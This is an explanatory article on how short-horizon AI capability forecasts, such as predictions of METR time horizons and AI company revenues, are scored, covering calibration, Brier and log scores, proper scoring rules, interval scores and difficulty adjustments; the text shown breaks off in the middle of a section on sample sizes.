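# Short-horizon AI forecasts: how they are scored and why their calibration is hard to judge

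## What a short-horizon AI forecast is and what calibration means

A short-horizon AI forecast is a prediction about what artificial intelligence will do, earn or change, made between a few weeks and about a year before the outcome is known. That interval is the forecast horizon. Researchers, company leaders, investors and hobbyists publish many such predictions, and people judge them once the date has passed, or often sooner. They usually call a forecaster who did well "well calibrated", a statistical term with a narrower meaning than people tend to give it.

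One such forecast comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what the longest "80% time horizon" achieved by any model would be by the end of the year, as measured on the tasks of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The figure had risen in under three weeks by about five-sixths of the amount that the median expert expected by December. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* pointed out that more than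 seven months of 2026 remained.

Whether that makes it a bad forecast depends partly on what METR measures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to test and score AI models. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve for the chance of success against the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The 80% is the model's success rate, not a forecaster's confidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading the result as the time a model can work unattended, since models usually finish such tasks several times faster than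 people do. Equal multiples of time also don't mean equal steps in difficulty, which matters for anyone who forecasts by counting past doublings. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### The forms forecasts take, and who makes them

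The simplest kind of forecast is a probability for an event. In January 2026 a forecaster who now works at METR gave a 10% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated by the end of the year, with no humans needed for ideas or implementation. The same person also forecast a number, the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026. The best model in January had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend of slightly under two doublings a year pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up recently, the forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of around 15 and an 80th of around 40. The range between those two percentiles is a 60% credible interval, which means the forecaster thinks it has a 60% chance of containing the true value.

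A month later, a new model measured at about 12 hours, and the forecaster published a new guess in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The guess for the end of the year was "over 100 hours", if anyone could still measure it, but this time the forecaster gave no probability. Many public predictions about AI also lack one.

Prediction markets express a forecast as a price. *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, lists a series of thresholds, and traders set a price for each that can be read as a probability. Early in 2026 the prices implied a 53% chance of a horizon above 20 hours, 34% for above 24 and 14% for above 40. Enough thresholds give a full distribution. Here the median is a little over 20 hours and the middle 60% runs from about 14 to about 34, so the traders' views were rather similar to the Planned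 Obsolescence forecaster's, although the two forecasts look at first like answers to different questions.

Other forecasts give a date. *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, concerns Google models of a particular size. Its "community prediction", which came from one forecaster, was July 2029, with the middle half of the probability between December 2028 and March 2030.

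A scenario tells a story about how events might unfold, and to grade it one needs the numbers behind the story. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, came with such numbers. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one contributor's April model gave 2027 as the median year for an AI that codes better than the best humans, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. An update in May moved the median to 2029 and the interval to 2026–2052. A story can follow only one path, and a reader who knows only the story will not guess how wide those ranges were. (The Metaculus question and the scenario both look further ahead than a year, but short-range forecasts come in the same shapes.)

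LEAP brings together more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists with 60 superforecasters, who were selected for their top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments covered geopolitics, and one was sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Skill at forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to AI. After 38 near-term questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that participants had underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters".

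Other surveys are open to anyone. The annual survey by the AI Futures Project and AI Digest covers benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion, and its 2025 edition ranked 413 people. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the headline figure for each question is the median of the respondents' medians, which may not match any one respondent's view. Company leaders and commentators mostly forecast in interviews and essays, where few people give probabilities.

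### Calibration, discrimination and accuracy

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the events to which they give probability *p*, a share *p* happens, and if this holds for every value of *p* they use. Writing *F* for the stated probability and *Y* for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), the condition is

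P(*Y* = 1 | *F* = *p*) = *p*.

Things that a calibrated person calls 80% likely happen four times in five, and things they call 10% likely happen one time in ten. For numerical forecasts, the corresponding test is coverage, the share of credible intervals that contained the true value. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time, and half of all outcomes are higher than the forecaster's median estimates.

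A calibrated forecaster can still be of very little use. Suppose five of ten yes-or-no questions about AI resolve "yes", and the ten represent a long run of similar questions, so luck plays no part. Ann knows that about half of such questions resolve "yes" and answers 50% every time. Ben studies each question and answers 95% for five, four of which resolve "yes", and 5% for the other five, one of which resolves "yes".

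| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | What happened | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on all ten | 5 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 95% on five, 5% on five | 4 of 5, and 1 of 5 | 0.18 |
| Ben, with milder numbers | 80% on five, 20% on five | 4 of 5, and 1 of 5 | 0.16 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but someone using her forecasts can't tell which five events to prepare for. She lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Ben discriminates well but is overconfident, since his 95% events happen 80% of the time and his 5% events happen 20% of the time.

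Accuracy is how close forecasts come to outcomes overall, as measured by a score. The last column uses one common score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, on which lower is better. Ben scores better than Ann despite his poor calibration. If he had sorted the questions the same way but said 80% and 20%, he would also have been calibrated and would have scored even better. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a statistical paper on comparing forecasts, makes the same distinction between calibration and discrimination. The standard curve for discrimination doesn't change as long as the probabilities stay in the same order, so it is the same whether Ben says 95% or 80%.

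Unlike Ann, real forecasters don't know the base rate in advance. The share of "yes" answers among next year's AI questions depends on how fast AI advances and where the question writers set their thresholds, so forecasters would need some knowledge to achieve even Ann's uninformative kind of calibration.

### Why one outcome cannot settle it

Calibration is defined over groups of forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about one in five of them should fail to happen. A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the stated probability was exactly 0% or 100%, and it can never establish that the forecaster is calibrated.

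The Planned Obsolescence range shows how calibration works for numerical forecasts. The forecaster gave a 20% chance that the longest 50% horizon would end the year above 40 hours. If it does, the range will have missed, which would be some evidence that it was too low. But a calibrated forecaster who publishes many such ranges will see about a fifth of the results land above the top. The LEAP experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is even harder to grade, because the institute's announcement gives each group's median without a range. We can't tell from it whether the typical expert thought 6 hours was quite possible or very unlikely.

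The 50% in METR's time horizon figures describes a collection of tasks, much as a forecaster's 80% describes a collection of predictions. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed on about half of the tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

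### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram is the usual way to show calibration. It groups forecasts by stated probability (all those near 10%, all those near 20%, and so on) and plots a dot for each group. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability, from 0% to 100%, and the vertical axis shows how often the events happened. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every dot lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right.

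Ann's diagram has a single dot in the centre, on the diagonal. Ben's has two dots, one at 5% across and 20% up, and the other at 95% across and 80% up. The line through Ben's dots is flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. An underconfident forecaster produces a line steeper than the diagonal.

A third pattern matters at least as much for AI. If every question has the form "Will AI reach this level by this date?" and the forecaster consistently underestimates progress, events will happen more often than forecast at every level of confidence, and all the dots will lie above the diagonal. The dots will lie below it if the forecaster consistently overestimates progress.

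The number of forecasts behind each dot also matters. Each of Ben's dots is based on five questions, so one different outcome would have moved it by 20 percentage points, and his 95% group would have looked either perfect or very poor.

### Why the short horizon looks like the easy case

Long-range forecasts about AI can't be scored for many years. In spring 2026, for example, the median LEAP expert predicted that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050, on the condition that most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. A forecast for December can be scored by January or a little later, and the forecaster can build up a record by forecasting again each year.

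People want to use that record to decide whose long-range views to trust, but a year of scores hardly helped with this among the AI Futures Project's 2025 respondents. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 had done about as well on the one-year questions as those who expected it later. The project was therefore right to include the qualifier when it observed that respondents had been about right on benchmark scores and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which "naively" put the world on track for 2030.

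The record is hard to read even as a guide to short-range calibration alone. Questions that resolve quickly may still be few, and the 38 resolved questions from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered several subjects besides AI. One strong new model can settle many questions in the same direction. People may also disagree about what happened. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview as 4 hours, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours lies between the two. METR has called its results above 16 hours unreliable, and by November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The choice of questions, and of the simple rule used for comparison,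 affects which forecasters look good. Graders often score predictions before the deadline, many predictions include no probability, and forecasters' later reports of their own surprise depend on how well they remember what they used to think.

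## How probabilities and ranges are scored

The average squared error in the table of Ann's and Ben's forecasts is the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions. For a single question it is

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability of "yes" and *y* is 1 if the answer turns out to be "yes" and 0 if it is "no". A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", which doubles every score. The contest described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) used a scale of this kind, running from 0 to 2, so anyone comparing Brier scores from two places should check how each place calculates them.

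The main alternative is the log score:

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened).

A perfect forecast again scores 0 under the log score, and always saying 50% scores 0.69. Scores have no upper limit, and someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores infinity. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* leaves out the minus sign, so higher scores are better on that site.

### Proper scoring rules

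A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives them a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The score they expect is

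*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, and the squared term is zero only when *p* = *q*, so reporting any other probability makes the expected score worse.

For the log score, the forecaster expects a score of −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*). Its slope with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when *p* equals *q*, so the forecaster again does best by reporting the probability they actually believe.

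Absolute error, the distance between *p* and *y*, isn't proper. Its expected value is *q* + *p*(1 − 2*q*), which is linear in *p* and therefore always lowest at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 if they report 70% but only 0.30 if they report 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration would worsen their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. Awarding points equal to the probability given to the actual outcome is equivalent to using absolute error. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists this "linear score" among the improper rules that people still commonly use.

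A small change to a proper score can make it improper. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed a "Brier Index" for the Forecasting Research Institute, equal to (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so that perfect foresight earns 100% and always saying 50% earns 50%. They first wrote that the index was strictly proper because the Brier score is, but readers objected, and they published a correction in March 2026. With a single question, the square root undoes the squaring, so the index is absolute error on a reversed scale, which isn't proper. The incentive to misreport shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In their example of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the report with the best expected score is already very close to 70%. The index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, as long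 as the root is taken after averaging.

Prizes can have a similar effect. Under a proper rule, honest probabilities give forecasters the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes football prediction tournaments in a university mathematics department. Players just behind the leader near the end have a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe, since they can win only through a lucky gamble. When MacKay was leading, he submitted more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. Probabilities from a contest with a large first prize may therefore differ from what the forecasters believe.

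Even where the incentives are right, a proper score only gives people a reason to report what they believe. Someone can sincerely assign a 90% probability to events that happen 60% of the time.

### The cost of a confident miss

The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster thinks something very unlikely and it happens.

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Log score |
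|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The forecaster who said 2.3% does only about 14% worse than the one who said 8.6% under the Brier score, but 54% worse under the log score. The Brier score can't exceed 1, so a forecast that is already badly wrong can't score much worse. The log score adds the same penalty each time the probability given to the actual outcome falls by the same factor.

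The Brier and log scores also penalize small errors differently. As the proof above shows, a wrong probability adds the square of the error to the expected Brier penalty, whatever the true probability is. Saying 46% when the truth is 50% adds 0.0016, and so does saying 1% when the truth is 5%. Under the log score, the second error adds about thirteen times as much as the first. That seems right for somebody preparing for rare disasters, since 1% and 5% can justify quite different precautions. Metaculus gives this as its reason for preferring log scores.

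The drawback is that one mistake can dominate a forecaster's record. Metaculus limits this effect by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The FluSight Challenge, an influenza forecasting contest, instead cut off log scores at −10. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) notes that a log score with such a cut-off is no longer proper.

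Because the penalties differ, two proper rules can disagree about which forecaster is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that when forecasters are imperfect, the disagreement can persist however much data is collected. For example, if one of twenty unlikely events happens, a forecaster who said 1% for all of them has a mean Brier score of 0.049 and a mean log score of 0.24, while one who said 12% for all of them scores 0.052 and 0.23. Lower is better on both, so the bolder forecaster wins on the Brier score and the more cautious one wins on the log score. Neither was calibrated, because 5% of the events happened.

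### Three forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings

AI Digest's survey for 2025 includes a set of forecasts small enough to score by hand. OpenAI rated the dangers of its models as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and respondents gave the probability that each rating would rise during the year. Three of the ratings rose, and a fourth question was annulled. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published the median forecasts, which can be used to calculate the scores.

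| Risk area and change in rating | Median forecast | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.51 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | 0.4900 | 1.20 |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | 0.1225 | 0.43 |
| Mean | | 0.2575 | 0.72 |

Forecasting 50% on every question would have given a Brier score of 0.25 and a logarithmic score of 0.69. The survey's median forecasts did slightly worse on both measures, although they were on the correct side of 50% for two questions out of three. They would have done better on absolute error, with 0.483 compared with 0.5 for the constant 50% forecast.

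Neither result supports a strong conclusion. The weapons question contributes nearly two-thirds of the total Brier score. If OpenAI had left that one rating at medium, the mean would have been 0.124, and the same forecasts would have looked very good. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability *p* expects a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.226 over these three forecasts. The actual score was 0.03 worse than that, and one outcome going the other way would have more than made up the difference.

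The forecasts are also medians of many people's answers, so their scores describe the group rather than any one respondent. MacKay explains that with the usual proper scores, an average forecast does better than the individual forecasts do on average. For example, if one person says 20% and another says 100% about an event that happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0, with a mean of 0.32, but their average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. Medians usually benefit in the same way, but this isn't guaranteed.

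### Splitting the Brier score into parts

A mean Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, and also with something that has nothing to do with the forecaster. To separate them, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Let *p*ₖ be the probability stated in group *k*, *f*ₖ the share of events in the group that happened, *w*ₖ the group's share of all forecasts, and *f* the share of all events that happened. Then

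Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the derivation. Within a group, a share *f*ₖ of the forecasts scores (*p*ₖ − 1)² and the rest score *p*ₖ². The average is *p*ₖ² − 2*p*ₖ*f*ₖ + *f*ₖ, which equals (*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² + *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ). Averaged over the groups, the squared gap becomes the first sum in the formula. The remaining term, *f*ₖ(1 − *f*ₖ), averages to *f*(1 − *f*) minus the variance of the group frequencies, which are the formula's other two terms.

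The sum of (*p*ₖ − *f*ₖ)² is calibration error, the vertical distance between the dots and the diagonal on a reliability diagram, squared and averaged. The sum with the minus sign is discrimination, which grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the overall frequency. The last term, *f*(1 − *f*), is base-rate uncertainty, which is largest when half of all events happen and zero when all or none do. Statisticians call these three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The names mislead newcomers because a low "reliability" is good and "resolution" has nothing to do with resolving a question.

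Ann and Ben faced the same ten questions, half of which resolved "yes", so their base-rate uncertainty is the same.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 50% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben, 95% and 5% | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1825 |
| Ben, 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Ben's overconfidence adds only 0.0225 to his score, and his skill at sorting the questions subtracts four times as much. Judged by total score alone, he seems more trustworthy than Ann, and for some purposes he is. But if a company used his forecasts to buy protection against any event with a chance above 10%, it would ignore every event to which he gave 5%, and a fifth of those events would happen. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that a decision that weighs a probability against costs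 needs the probability to be right, and a good Brier score doesn't establish that.

A perfect calibration term, such as Ann's, can be just as misleading. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes that a forecaster can combine perfect calibration with no discrimination only by always stating the base rate. For these reasons, it is sensible to publish several measures together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends at least the Brier score, the log score and a measure of calibration.

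The split needs plenty of data, however. In the OpenAI example every event happened, so *f* is 1, discrimination and base-rate uncertainty are both zero, and the whole 0.2575 counts as calibration error. Applied correctly, the formula gives some calibration error for any forecast below 100% when every event in the sample happens, as it did in this tiny one.

Graders also have to decide which forecasts to group together, such as whether 62% and 67% belong in the same group. According to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), minor changes to the groups can produce drastically different reliability diagrams, and the calibration term is also unstable, though less so with large datasets. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* describes a method that chooses the groups automatically. It merges neighbouring forecasts until the observed frequency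 never falls as the stated probability rises, then compares the original forecasts with the corrected ones. The resulting parts of the score always add up exactly and are never negative, and the method also works for the log score. It removes the grader's discretion over grouping, which is valuable when forecasters' reputations are at stake, but it can't supply missing outcomes.

### Scoring numbers and ranges

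Many AI forecasts concern quantities. Respondents to the 2025 survey also forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

The building block for scoring such forecasts is quantile loss, also known as pinball loss. Suppose a forecaster says that the quantity has a probability *τ* of falling below *x*, and it turns out to be *y*. The loss is

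*τ*(*y* − *x*) if *y* is above *x*, and (1 − *τ*)(*x* − *y*) if *y* is below it.

For a 90th percentile forecast, every billion dollars by which revenue exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and every billion by which it falls short adds 0.1. Raising the forecast *x* slightly increases the loss by 1 − *τ* per dollar if the outcome is lower and reduces it by *τ* per dollar if the outcome is higher. These effects balance on average when the chance of a lower outcome is exactly *τ*, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the percentile they actually believe.

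At the median, the loss is half the absolute error, which for the survey's forecast is 7.2. Absolute error is therefore a good rule for medians, even though it is a bad one for probabilities. The median of a yes-or-no outcome is either 0 or 1, so absolute error rewards forecasters for reporting 0 or 1 instead of their actual probability.

For a range, Bracher and colleagues recommend the interval score. If the range from *l* to *u* is a central credible interval with probability 1 − *α*, the score is

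(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the outcome missed the range).

Lower scores are better. A wider interval raises the score, and a miss raises it further, at a rate that depends on the confidence claimed. For an 80% interval, *α* is 0.2, so each unit of miss adds 10 to the score. The four intervals below are invented examples for the revenue question, in billions of dollars.

| 80% interval | Width | Penalty for missing 30.4 | Interval score |
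|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 25 | 15 | 10 × 5.4 = 54 | 69 |
| 10 to 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 to 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 29 to 30 | 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 5 |

Extending the top of the range from 25 to 40 adds 15 in width but removes a penalty of 54. The range from 0 to 100 contains the outcome, but it is so wide that it scores worse than the range from 10 to 25, which misses. The range with the best score in the table also misses, and it is only a billion dollars wide. Nobody could reasonably have been 80% sure of a range that narrow, and a forecaster who kept publishing such ranges would soon build up large penalties. But the interval score on a single question doesn't show whether the forecaster was lucky or knowledgeable, so graders have to check coverage separately, over many intervals.

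When a forecaster gives a median and several intervals, graders can combine them into a weighted interval score, as the COVID-19 Forecast Hub did with a median and eleven intervals. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes how to split this score into penalties for width, for forecasting too high and for forecasting too low. The split is more informative about calibration than the total. If nearly all of a forecaster's penalties across many AI questions come from forecasting too low, their ranges are too low.

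The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, applies to a complete distribution. Writing *F*(*x*) for the forecast probability that the outcome will be *x* or less, it is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*,

where **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} equals 1 if the outcome was *x* or less and 0 otherwise. In other words, it asks a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold ("Will revenue be $20 billion or less?"), takes the Brier score of each answer, and adds them all up. The prediction market on METR's time horizon, with its series of thresholds, was a coarse version of the same arrangement.

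The CRPS is in the units of the original quantity, which for the revenue question is billions of dollars. A forecaster who spread their probability evenly between $10 billion and $40 billion would score 3.5 on that question, and one who spread it evenly between $10 billion and $25 billion would score 10.4. For a forecast that puts all its probability on a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the survey's median, treated as a certainty, scores 14.4. People who gave distributions can therefore be compared with people who gave one number, but this means treating that number as certain, even though the person who gave it may have been unsure.

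The log score also works for quantities, using the height of the forecast distribution at the outcome instead of a probability. It ignores how close the rest of the distribution was to the outcome. Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of a case count that turned out to be 190. One had a mean of 60 and a wide spread, the other a mean of 80 and a narrower one. The forecast centred on 60 gets the better log score, because its longer tail made 190 slightly less implausible. But the one centred on 80 would have led a hospital to prepare more beds, and it does better on the weighted interval score. Metaculus asked its users which kind of rule they preferred for such questions, found opinion fairly evenly split, and kept the log score.

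Scores for quantities are harder to combine than scores for probabilities because the errors can be in different units. To average a revenue error of $14 billion with an error of 20 percentage points on a benchmark, a grader must first rescale them, and the choice of scale affects which forecaster wins. The grader could also reasonably measure revenue in multiples of its starting value or on a logarithmic scale, which would change how much one year of exceptional growth counts.

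### Baseline and peer scores

A raw score is hard to read without something to compare it to. Metaculus publishes two comparisons, both made from the log score. The Baseline score measures a forecast against equal probabilities for all outcomes. For a yes-or-no question it is

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1),

where *p* is now the probability given to whatever happened. Saying 50% earns 0 and certainty about the right answer would earn 100. A forecaster who says 80% gets +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't, so one who believes 80% expects +28. If they exaggerate to 90%, their expected score drops to +21. The medians for the three OpenAI questions would have earned +26, −74 and +38, an average of about −3.

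The Peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the same question. It is 100 times the difference between the forecaster's log score (in the version where higher is better) and the average log score of the others. The Peer scores of all participants on a question sum to zero. A forecaster cannot change the others' log scores, so the Peer score is also proper.

Suppose three people had answered the weapons question with 30%, 20% and 10%. When the rating rose, their Peer scores would have been +75, +14 and −90. The person who said 30% would have had a high Peer score because their forecast was much less wrong than the others, but a Baseline score of −74 because it was still worse than a forecast of 50%.

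This limits what a Peer score can show about AI forecasters. If a whole field expects progress to be slower than it turns out to be, the least pessimistic member gets positive scores year after year while remaining badly calibrated. The Peer score does correct well for hard questions, because everyone does worse on them. Metaculus uses it to rank people who answered different sets of questions. When its staff first ranked users by average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions. To guard against luck, they now treat anyone who has answered fewer than 40 questions as having answered 40, with a score of zero on each added question.

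### Difficulty-adjusted scores

The decomposition shows why some such correction is needed. A forecaster who knows only the base rate *f* scores *f*(1 − *f*), which is 0.25 when half of events happen and 0.0475 when 5% do, so everyone looks accurate when most of the events are improbable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives an example with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events who lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 looks better, with an average of about 0.1. In a test of seven AI models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to which question was asked and 0.5% to which model answered it.

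ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, has to deal with this because its forecasters rarely answer the same questions. It tests how well AI models predict real events and compares them with superforecasters. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, began with plain Brier scores, which were adequate while everybody answered one list. The benchmark later adopted a difficulty-adjusted score, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes out as

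adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain that the institute estimates a question's difficulty in two ways. For questions taken from prediction markets, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. If the market price was 20% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.64. A forecaster who said 30% has a raw score of 0.49, which is 0.15 better than the market's. Questions generated from datasets have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a term for the forecaster and a term for the question. Questions on which good forecasters did badly get a high difficulty.

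In the institute's simulations, where the true order of skill was known, rankings from the adjusted score correlated with it at 0.91, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports these figures and then tests the adjustment on the benchmark's real data. Subtracting the market's error assumes that each forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters who draw hard questions get slightly too much credit. The effect was negligible for the superforecasters.

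A forecaster's published score can change without any new forecasts. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024 and have not changed them since, yet their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. It fell because the average difficulty of all questions, which enters everyone's score, had gone up. Readers who compared the two figures would have mistaken this for a decline in skill.

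The same gap in time affects the benchmark's best-known finding. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It warned that the comparison depends on an extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already objected that the AI systems and superforecasters had not forecast the same questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The adjusted score can support a claim about relative accuracy but not about calibration, because an overconfident forecaster with good discrimination can get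 the same adjusted score as a calibrated forecaster with worse discrimination.

### Averaging over time

Forecasters on Metaculus can update their forecasts until a question closes, and the site scores each forecast for as long as it stands. Its help page gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, says 40% on the second and 70% on the third, leaves it unchanged on the fourth, and says 80% on the fifth. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27.

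Many AI questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date. Such a question can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end, so it may end early. If a forecaster's score were averaged over only the days before resolution, they could game it by saying 99% at the start, when the only possible resolution is "yes", and lowering the figure later.

Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of being fired after a review this week and, if they survive it, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. If scores were averaged only over the time before the question resolved, honest forecasts of 24% now and 5% after the review would earn an expected +36, while opening with 99% would earn +68. Metaculus therefore counts the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a score of zero and includes it in the average. The honest forecasts would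 then earn an expected +56, and opening with 99% would earn +48. Someone who correctly predicts an AI milestone that arrives in February, long before the question was due to close, may therefore get a tiny score.

Time-averaging encourages people to keep their forecasts current, which is useful to anyone who consults the site. It is a less clean test of judgement, because a user who forgets to update may score badly through lack of time, as Metaculus acknowledges. An average can also hide differences in accuracy between early and late forecasts. A forecaster who was far too sceptical in January but followed the news closely from June may get a respectable score for the year, though a person planning the year would have needed the January forecast.

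Counting the same outcome many times can distort a measure of calibration. If someone says 90% about one question for 300 days, a reliability diagram made from daily forecasts gains 300 entries in its 90% group, and all of them are right or wrong together. Using one forecast per question, taken at a time fixed beforehand, avoids this. Metaculus's "spot" score does so, by default using the forecast standing when the site first reveals the community's prediction. The AI Digest survey scored forecasts recorded about a year ahead, so its respondents could not improve their results by following the news afterwards.

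## How many resolved questions a verdict on calibration needs

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to each of 20 independent events. If the forecaster is calibrated, the most likely result is that 16 of them happen, but luck will usually produce some other number. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result. For *n* events that each have probability *p*, the chance that exactly *k* happen is

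P(*k*) = *n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) × *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

The table compares this forecaster with an overconfident one, who also says 80% but whose events really happen 65% of the time.

| Events that happen, out of 20 | True rate 80% | True rate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or fewer | 3% | 40% |
| 13 to 19 | 96% | 60% |
| All 20 | 1% | under 0.1% |

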